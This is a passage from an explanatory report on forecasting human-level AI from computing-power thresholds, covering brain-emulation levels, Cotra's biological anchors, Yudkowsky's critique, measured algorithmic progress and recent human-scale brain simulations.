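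If price-performance grows at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the date by the time price-performance takes to grow tenfold. Estimates of that time vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* put it at 8.2 years, based on 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Earlier GPU studies had found anything from 5.0 to 14.7 years. Kurzweil's two estimates, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹, differ by a factor of a thousand. That difference moves the date by less than nine years on his formula, but by 25 years if tenfold growth takes 8.2 years and by 44 if it takes 14.7.

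The choice of threshold matters more if growth slows. Suppose the first tenfold gain takes 5 years and each later one takes 10% longer than the last. A threshold two orders of magnitude away then takes 10.5 years to reach, instead of 10 at a steady rate. One that is ten orders away takes 80 years instead of 50, and the tenth order alone takes almost 12. If price-performance levels off completely, as it does on the S-curves in Sandberg's model, a threshold above the ceiling is never reached, so an error in the threshold can change whether the forecast gives a date.

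### When the threshold matters more than the trend

The hardware date is the starting year plus D × x, where D is the decade time and x is the number of orders of magnitude still to go. Let σx be the typical error in x that comes from not knowing the threshold, and σD the typical error in the decade time. Each affects the date in its own way:

**error from the threshold = D × σx**

**error from the trend = x × σD**

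Suppose the decade time is 5 years, give or take 1, and the threshold is uncertain by two orders of magnitude. The threshold then contributes an error of 10 years, however far away it is. The trend contributes 5 years when there are five orders to go and 13 years when there are thirteen. The two are equal when:

**x = σx × D / σD**

In this example that is ten orders. For anything closer, a forecaster gains more from studying brains than from studying chip prices.

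Sandberg and Bostrom put the decade time, the time computing power takes to grow tenfold, at 5.6 years, with a range of 3.5 to 8.7. If that is a 95% range, the typical error is about 1.3 years. With a threshold uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the threshold and the growth rate then add equal error to the date when available computing power is between eight and nine orders short of the threshold. In 2007, the computing power $1 million could buy was 5.6 orders short of their spiking network (level 4), so the threshold was the larger source of error. It was 9.6 orders short of electrophysiology (level 5), where the two errors were about the same size. It was more than 30 orders short of simulating single molecules (level 10), where the error from the growth rate dominated. The best-known date in their table, 2201, is therefore also the one that depends most on the growth rate.

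Epoch AI's 90% interval for AI chips, 4.5 to 7.5 years, implies a typical error of about 0.9 years. With that error, the threshold adds more uncertainty than the trend to all five dates in the 5.8-year column. For 10¹⁶, the threshold adds nearly 12 years and the trend less than 2.

However, the interval reflects only twelve quarters of data, and there is good reason to widen it. In the earlier GPU study, Epoch AI called a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 implausible, but its newer estimate is 1.7 years. The two studies measure different things, since the newer one adjusts for shorter number formats and gives more weight to widely sold chips, but the change shows that a trend can easily leave its expected range. If the typical error is 2.5 years instead of 0.9, the trend and the threshold contribute equally at between four and five orders of magnitude. The trend then matters more for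 10²² and 10²⁵, but the threshold still dominates for 10¹⁶.

The formula for the trend error also assumes a single unknown rate that holds until the forecast date. If each tenfold gain instead took a random time, independent of the others, fast and slow periods would partly cancel. The error would then grow with the square root of x, and at thirteen orders of magnitude it would be under 4 years instead of 13. Nordhaus's record lies between the two cases, because its fast and slow periods each lasted about a decade.

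The trend error shrinks as time passes, because less of the trend remains to be predicted. Larger budgets also shrink it, because they reduce the number of orders of magnitude of computing power still to be gained. The error from the threshold shrinks only if somebody learns more about what the machine has to do. Forecasters in the 1970s had reason to worry about both errors. A well-funded project today has already reached, or is close to, most thresholds near the middle of the published range, so almost all the disagreement about the date is about the threshold.

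### What could justify a threshold

A forecaster first has to decide what the machine is for. Sandberg and Bostrom draw a comparison with programs that imitate old computers. If such a program only has to return the result of a calculation, it can skip the old machine's internal steps, but if it has to reproduce an effect from analogue video equipment, it may need to simulate the electronics in detail.

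The threshold for emulating a brain can also change with the goal. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's measures of success is an emulation that can do all the tasks of some normal human job. The strictest version is a personal Turing test, in which people who knew the original person cannot tell whether the answers come from that person or the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom set this measure aside because it is hard to define.

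Fiala thought copying an individual required at least a spiking network, but some others at the workshop thought it required at least electrophysiology. At the current rate, the published thresholds for these two levels would be reached 23 years apart, or about 12 after correcting the arithmetic. Anyone who uses these thresholds to date human-level AI adds those years for the ability to copy a particular individual, which most jobs do not require.

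The threshold for emulation also depends on evidence of scale separation. If a spiking model of a worm behaved like the worm in many different situations, and adding ion channels didn't change its behaviour, that would be evidence that emulating a worm doesn't require level 5. It would be weaker evidence about humans, whose neurons and behaviour are more varied. Without such results, choosing level 4 over level 6 is a guess.

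The cautious choice of threshold depends on the decision. Someone planning to build an emulation should want a high threshold, one that is almost certainly enough. Someone preparing for the effects of AI needs to know how early it could arrive, so the cautious choice for them is a low but credible threshold.

An existing system that performs a task is better evidence than any count of synapses, because it shows directly how much computation is enough for that task. Deep Blue played chess at the world champion's level with only a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. But a system shows only how much computation its own tasks require. Adding up the computation used by separate programs for chess, translation and driving would leave out whatever people use to learn new tasks.

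A threshold based on performance also falls over time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compiled current and past prices of running language models on standard tests. They found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, or tenfold in 1.0 to 1.4 years. Chip performance per dollar improves only 1.49-fold a year. If prices reflect costs, other sources, including better methods, smaller models and perhaps thinner profit margins, account for a further factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. A forecast that holds its threshold fixed leaves out most of this decline.

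The decline starts only after some system has reached that level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the recent progress on hard tests required more expensive models. The first machine to do something may therefore need far more computation than later ones, just as Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to include detail that later ones could drop. The price of running current models on older tests is probably too optimistic a guide to when human-level AI will first arrive.

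### Whether forecasters choose convenient dates

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power lie between 10¹² and 10¹⁸. With a budget of $1,000 and the current growth rate, that range allows any hardware date from about 2013 to 2047. A forecaster could start with a preferred year, calculate the threshold it implies, and then find a respectable source for that number.

No study has directly tested whether forecasters do this, but Armstrong and Sotala tested two related suspicions about AI predictions in general. The first is that predictors always say AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to excite people but late enough to spare the predictor embarrassment if it doesn't arrive. The second, called the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

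Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and they found the same pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed.

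The comparison between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The comparison used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and one of its categories was "expert authority". Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

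Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across many tasks, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The preference for that period therefore remained after the correction in the first two groups, though the numbers are small. People who sincerely expect AI in 20 years are also more likely to work on it or write about it, so the pattern does not prove that anyone chose a date for convenience.

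In the accidental comparison, predictions based on expert authority looked much like those based on models or arguments. Grace remarked that Kurzweil gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned hardware. He may have used the calculation to justify a date he already had or, more innocently, he may have done the calculation once and not repeated it every time.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented case to show that the argument from failed predictions is also flawed. Suppose that for thirty years people have split their predictions evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. Many of the 10-year predictions have now failed, but most of the 30-year ones have not yet come due, so the failures are mostly short predictions even though people's habits haven't changed. If the failures resemble the full set of predictions, recent predictions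 must differ from old ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

AI Impacts thinks there is only weak evidence that people predict AI a fixed number of years ahead. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions, but most of them were made in the same two decades. The six predictions from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie had a median of 50 years, so the early optimism may have been typical only of people who spoke in public.

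The Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, did worse. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the data with duplicates and survey summaries removed, leaving 65 predictions. In this version, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted number of years until AI is −0.017, practically zero. If people fitted the date to their own lifespans, older predictors would expect AI sooner.

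The Maes-Garreau law may hold better for predictions of uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, than for AI in general, because uploading could save the predictor's life more directly. Pattie Maes reportedly compared public predictions of uploading with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy and found that they matched, but according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data. The same pattern could appear in forecasts of brain emulation, since copying an individual brain is a form of uploading.

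Selective publication is a better-supported source of error. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Record-keeping can add to this bias. The collection includes Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. The median date in public statements is up to a decade earlier than in surveys.

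People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. In the cleaned data, the median AGI researcher writing since 2000 expected human-level AI in 2033, and the median for other AI researchers was 2051. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this kind of selection makes predictions too early by an amount on the order of decades. Selection could affect hardware forecasts even if every forecaster is honest, because people who think the threshold is low get early dates and have more reason to publish them.

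There is only mixed evidence that the main hardware forecasters chose convenient dates. Kurzweil and Moravec were both born in 1948, so dates around 2030 fall in their early eighties, about when the Maes–Garreau law would put them. But Moravec's first forecast was for 1984, when he would be in his thirties, and he later raised his threshold a hundredfold, which made his dates later. His forecasts also moved further away, from about 10 years ahead in 1974 to at least 30 years ahead from the mid-1980s. Kurzweil's record is more suspicious because he lowered his threshold but kept his date of 2029, although a more realistic firing rate supports the lower threshold.

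*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. A hardware calculation is a model, but it has that advantage only if the forecaster chooses the threshold before seeing the date. Sandberg and Bostrom avoided choosing a single threshold by publishing a date for every one they could estimate.

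## Thresholds for training a system instead of running one

Sandberg and Bostrom's thresholds, like Moravec's and Kurzweil's, are speeds. An estimate such as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives the speed a computer needs to run a finished system, but not the amount of computation needed to produce that system. Machine learning requires a great deal of computation because a training program runs the unfinished system on an enormous number of examples and keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company might therefore be able to run a human-level system long before it could afford to train one.

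Training compute is a total number of operations, in FLOP, with no "per second". To base it on the brain, a forecaster has to multiply the brain's speed by the time it spends learning. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate, and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to grow from infancy to peak productivity:

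**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

A computer a thousand times as fast as the brain could do a lifetime of the brain's computation, about 10²⁴ operations, in under 12 days. Cotra estimated, optimistically, that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations of training in 2020, so 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $10 million, which many companies could have afforded. If one lifetime of computation were enough with the methods of the time, somebody could already have trained a human-level system.

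### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned Carlsmith's study. Her draft report is the most complete reworking of the older method. It forecasts "transformative AI" (TAI), which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods. For most of her estimates of training compute she used a formula with three factors:

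**training FLOP = F × H × N**

F is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the system takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of that length that training requires. Cotra estimated from existing networks that N grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8.

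Cotra was less sure about the horizon length than about the other two, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A system learning to predict the next word of a text gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A system learning to plan a research programme might need years of simulated experience before anyone could judge the result.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how much experience machines need to learn a skill. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, whereas professionals need a few years. Cotra expected a transformative system to need something closer to the human ability to pick up new skills. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a machine to have it might require feedback on a similar timescale.

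Developers can also shorten the horizon by having a system imitate human experts, or by having people reward steps that they expect to help later. OpenAI's system for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. That was enough because the system's excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

Cotra worked through the example of a system that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price for computation. She was not surprised that nobody had paid so much for something of so little commercial value.

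She considered six hypotheses for the transformative system. Three assume a neural network that performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. These three differ only in the horizon, which is up to 17 minutes, from 17 minutes to 12 days, or from 12 days to 32 years.

The genome anchor keeps the same speed but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, a far smaller space than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a system that compact. On this assumption, the video-game learner would have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had managed to build one.

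The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs during one human upbringing. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because existing systems needed much more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for instance, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She also assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that a company would have built a transformative system if that were enough. This raised the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations.

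The evolution anchor counts the operations in all the nervous systems that led to humans. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

**10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

This is probably far more than a designer needs. AlphaStar's whole training run took about 10²³ operations, which at these rates equals the computation in a hundredth of a second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough, provided developers also had suitable data and environments.

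### How the anchor fixes the date

Cotra made simpler assumptions about affordability, which Hadshar lists in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. Every 2 to 3.5 years, better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result.

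The last column of the table applies these trends to each median separately. The calculation starts from 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, with an algorithmic halving time of 3 years and spending that reaches its limit in about 2047. It leaves out Cotra's limits on how far prices can fall and methods can improve, so the later dates may be too early.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Year affordable |
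|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2047 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2061 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2074 |
| More than evolution | – | 10% | not this century |

With every trend held fixed, the choice of anchor moves the date by 46 years. The older forecasts had the same problem with thresholds in FLOP/s. Cotra dealt with this by weighting the anchors instead of choosing one. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, this gave a 10% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

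She chose the weights by her own judgement, but the median is less sensitive to them than the table suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the report, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network, which has the most weight, barely changes the date. Somebody who was sure of short horizons, or of long ones, would get a very different date.

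The forecast also depends on the assumed trends in computing prices, spending, and algorithms. Hadshar put figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model without changing its anchors. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, expected prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Although they were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, their figures moved the median to about 2090. Their spending forecast soon proved too low. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a run in 2023 had already cost more.

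This model estimates only the year in which somebody could pay for the training. Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, allowed up to four more years for a developer to build and train the system and for it to affect the economy. He also replaced several of Cotra's inputs and got earlier dates.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. She put the probability at 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

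The most important reason was that she now required less of the system. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If people would need ten more years to create an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster could do it in one.

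Her main argument for long horizons had been that a system would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. A system for AI research might not need to, because it could work on programming tasks close to those it had trained on, with quick feedback. Much of the revision was therefore a shift towards an anchor that needs less training computation, which required no new estimate of the brain's computing power.

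In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the most from a given amount of computation when training data grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed slower growth in data, so the finding increased the computation needed to train a brain-sized network and moved her date later. A reader objected that it was strange for a more efficient training method to make AI seem further off. The objection is sound if the aim is a certain level of performance. The delay follows only if the system has to be about as large as a brain, and the finding gave no evidence for that requirement.

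### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he wrote his critique as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is set in 1988 with Moravec, whose book of that year projected strong AI for around 2010.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. He points out that nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. A forecaster who bases a date on a quantity that brains consume also has to show that machines will turn it into intelligence at a similar rate.

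Yudkowsky argued that Moravec was wrong to assume that once a computer could perform as many operations as a brain, somebody would know which operations to perform. Cotra estimated training compute instead of running compute, but Yudkowsky thought she had made the same mistake, because training a network the size of a brain does not guarantee general intelligence. He was confident that AI would arrive eventually, since brains prove that the problem has a solution. Predicting the year is much harder. For example, people foresaw nuclear weapons without predicting that they would arrive in 1945.

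Cotra's own figures lend this objection some support. The median estimate for training the medium-horizon network is 30 billion times the computation of a human lifetime. Most of that factor comes from assumptions about how much data a network needs and how long each stretch of experience must last, and biology provides little evidence about how today's training methods behave.

Cotra's framework made one rough, checkable prediction, that the AI systems of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice. She saw nothing that obviously contradicted this, but that is weak support because nobody has a good way to compare a language model with a mouse.

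Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he kept this separate from his criticism of the method. He expected researchers to find better approaches long before brute force became affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the dispute, attributes only one number to him, a half-serious even bet on 2030.

### Bounds instead of a causal model

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had asked when it would become affordable to build transformative AI by training one giant network with the methods of 2020. She had not claimed that developers would build it that way, and she expected other routes to appear over the longer term.

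*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, defends the method by arguing that the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence is a plausible ceiling on what engineers need, since evolution worked without understanding anything. If that much computation becomes affordable this century, anyone who expects AI only after 2100 should have a reason to think engineers will do worse than evolution. This argument does not require brains and computers to work alike.

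The ceiling is soft because Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations cover only what happened inside nervous systems. Developers would also have to simulate the world in which the animals lived, competed and died, or find a substitute for it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy proposes treating the estimate as a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky replies that the extra computation might not make up for ignorance of how to build AI. The calculation cannot rule this out, and the 10% probability Cotra gives to "more than evolution" is a guess at how likely it is.

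The method is even weaker as a lower bound, because a better algorithm could always need less computation. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that the report gives somebody who expects AI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their mind. The method still offers a useful but limited argument against confidence in very late dates, though it does not support 2050 in particular.

### What later measurements show

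Astral Codex Ten's retrospective concludes that Cotra got the general shape right but one input badly wrong. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. The computation in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as effective each year, so effective training compute grew 10.7-fold a year. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's trends from 2025 onwards imply only about 2.2-fold.

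Most of the gap comes from algorithms. Cotra, who warned that she had spent the least time on this input, relied mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, poorly defined goal than on a narrow test. The later measurements on language models show faster progress than the image recognition study found.

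*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures for yearly algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models to estimate a threefold gain, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold.

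*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) suggests a far higher rate, but this is the rate at which later developers can match an existing result. Comparison is also difficult because recent models can make up for less training with more computation when they answer. The speed of algorithmic progress evidently depends on what a researcher measures, but even the lower figures are at least twice what Cotra assumed.

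When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. A simple calculation gives much the same result. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach the equivalent of Cotra's lifetime anchor in 2025, her medium-horizon median in 2031 and her evolution anchor in 2037, so the range shrinks from 46 years to 12. Fast growth makes the choice of anchor matter less, as it did in Kurzweil's formula, but only while the growth lasts, and spending on training cannot keep multiplying at this rate for long.

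Astral Codex Ten's retrospective also claims that the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours. It relies on findings from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. This inference confuses the length of a task with the spacing of feedback during training. If a system that learned mainly by predicting the next word can do such tasks, short-horizon training achieved more than Cotra expected, which counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor. The evidence is not clear-cut, because companies now also train models by trial and error on longer tasks.

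Better algorithms also let a given amount of training compute produce a more capable system. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be modest by Cotra's standards. Under her 2022 inputs, a $1 billion training run would buy nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025.

A total of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times the computation of a human upbringing, but a hundredth of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, the lowest of her six. Her thresholds are for 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for six years of improvement. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020, which is above the lifetime median. At the sixfold rate, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, half the median for a brain-sized network with a short horizon.

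Better algorithms account for nearly half of the yearly growth in effective training compute, measured in orders of magnitude, according to the rates in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective. That partly fits Yudkowsky's expectation that better methods would arrive before brute force became affordable, although the improvements so far have been within the kind of machine learning that Cotra assumed. Researchers also need computation to test new methods, which a threshold for a single training run does not include.

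## What happened as computers passed the thresholds

In June 2022 the TOP500 ranking listed its first supercomputer above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is more than nearly all published estimates of the brain's computing power. The forecasts assumed that software would follow such hardware, either at once or after some years. AI software has followed, though mostly through methods the forecasters did not expect, but software for brain emulation has not.

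### When computers passed each threshold

The table shows the first TOP500 list on which the fastest machine exceeded each threshold. The ranking counts 64-bit operations on the Linpack test.

| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Example of its use | First machine above it | List | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's estimate from the retina | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |
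| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's 2005 estimate | K computer | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper estimate | Summit | June 2018 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, a spiking network | Frontier | June 2022 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Five machines now exceed 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, although TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) puts Germany's JUPITER at exactly 1.000 exaflops. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap extrapolated the supercomputer trend and gave 2019 as its published date for this threshold. Frontier reached it three years after that date and cost about $600 million, six times the budget the roadmap's dates imply. At the late-2025 price of AI chips and their recent rate of improvement, $1 million would buy this much computing power in about 2030, counting 8-bit operations. That is between the roadmap's recalculated date for supercomputers, 2026, and its date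 for ordinary computers, 2042.

A computer costing about $1,000 passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2018, if 8-bit operations count. Nvidia's RTX 2070 graphics card went on sale that October for $499, which left about $500 for the rest of the machine. Nvidia rates the card at about 119 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Data-centre chips cost more per operation and reached 10¹⁴ per $1,000 only around 2024. For 32-bit or 64-bit operations, $1,000 still does not buy 10¹⁴ per second. Nvidia rates the RTX 5080, which launched at $999 in January 2025, at about 56 trillion 32-bit operations per second and less than one trillion 64-bit ones.

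Kurzweil's formula gives 2017 for 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it was off by about a year at this threshold and in this format. It later overshot, predicting 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, while the RTX 5080 performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, roughly half of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

AI data centres have far more computing power than any ranked supercomputer, at least when calculating with low-precision numbers. Epoch AI puts the largest, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100 chips. Using the conversion rate in Epoch AI's profile of the site, that is about 2.9 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 2,900 times the published threshold for level 4. The published threshold for level 5, electrophysiology, is 10²² operations per second, but correcting the roadmap's arithmetic lowers it to 10²¹. Colossus 2 therefore reaches level 5 only on the corrected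 figure, and only if 8-bit numbers are precise enough to simulate voltages and ion channels, which they probably are not.

These capacities are estimates. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's electrical power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size in computing power would not change which level Colossus 2 reaches.

The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest by the start of 2028, with about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second, which is still below the published threshold for level 5 of about 10²². The combined computing power of all the sites Epoch AI tracks was equivalent to 15.8 million H100s in November 2026, according to ITPro. That is about 3 × 10²² operations per second, three times the threshold.

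### Simulations as large as a human brain

Computers fast enough to emulate a human brain as a spiking network have existed for four years, but nobody has emulated one. Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the current list.

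The simulation performed 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the peak speed of the 18,432 nodes it used. The main difficulty is delivering the spikes, which takes many scattered memory reads but little arithmetic. Messages between processors average 357 bytes, but the network approaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues' main improvements were bundling messages and sending some of them early, using the time a real signal takes to travel between brain regions.

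They also found a way to avoid storing the synapses. When a neuron fires, the program can recreate its connections from a random seed, so the same neuron always gets the same ones. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of what it had been. The method works only because the connections are random and never change. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store that person's actual connections and update them as the person learned.

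The wiring in this simulation comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which cannot show individual neurons. The researchers divided the brain into about 20,000 volumes and used scans to set the number of neurons in each and how likely each was to connect to the others. Volumes in the cortex contain almost 900,000 simulated neurons on average. The program draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve, and random background signals help keep the network active.

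The simulated synapses do not change with experience, because Feng and colleagues judged that biologists do not yet know enough about learning to set the rules for how synapses change across a whole brain. The simulation therefore falls short even of level 4, which includes changing synapses. It reproduces a resting brain, in both normal and epileptic conditions, and does not carry out tasks.

The earlier human-scale simulation on about 14,000 graphics processors also had 86 billion neurons, but fewer than half as many synapses. The mathematician Jianfeng Feng, who led the work, based the wiring on an MRI scan of his own brain. Schons reports that the simulation's predicted brain-scan signals correlated moderately with Feng's real ones. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model of this size has so many settings and a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons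 at each point.

Other teams have simulated less of the brain. A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but models the biophysics of each cell. The Allen Institute says researchers can use it to study how seizures spread. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a German plan to run a network with the 20 billion neurons of the human cortex on JUPITER.

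### Wiring maps of flies and mice

A brain emulation needs a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome. Of the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, only the roundworm and the fruit fly have complete ones. The first map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and took about 33 person-years of manual checking. A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This map includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the muscles, so researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

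Philip Shiu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model based on a map of the fly brain's wiring could match known circuits for feeding and grooming. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. The result gives some support to the hope that a simple spiking model will be enough. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, while learning matters more in the cortex of mammals.

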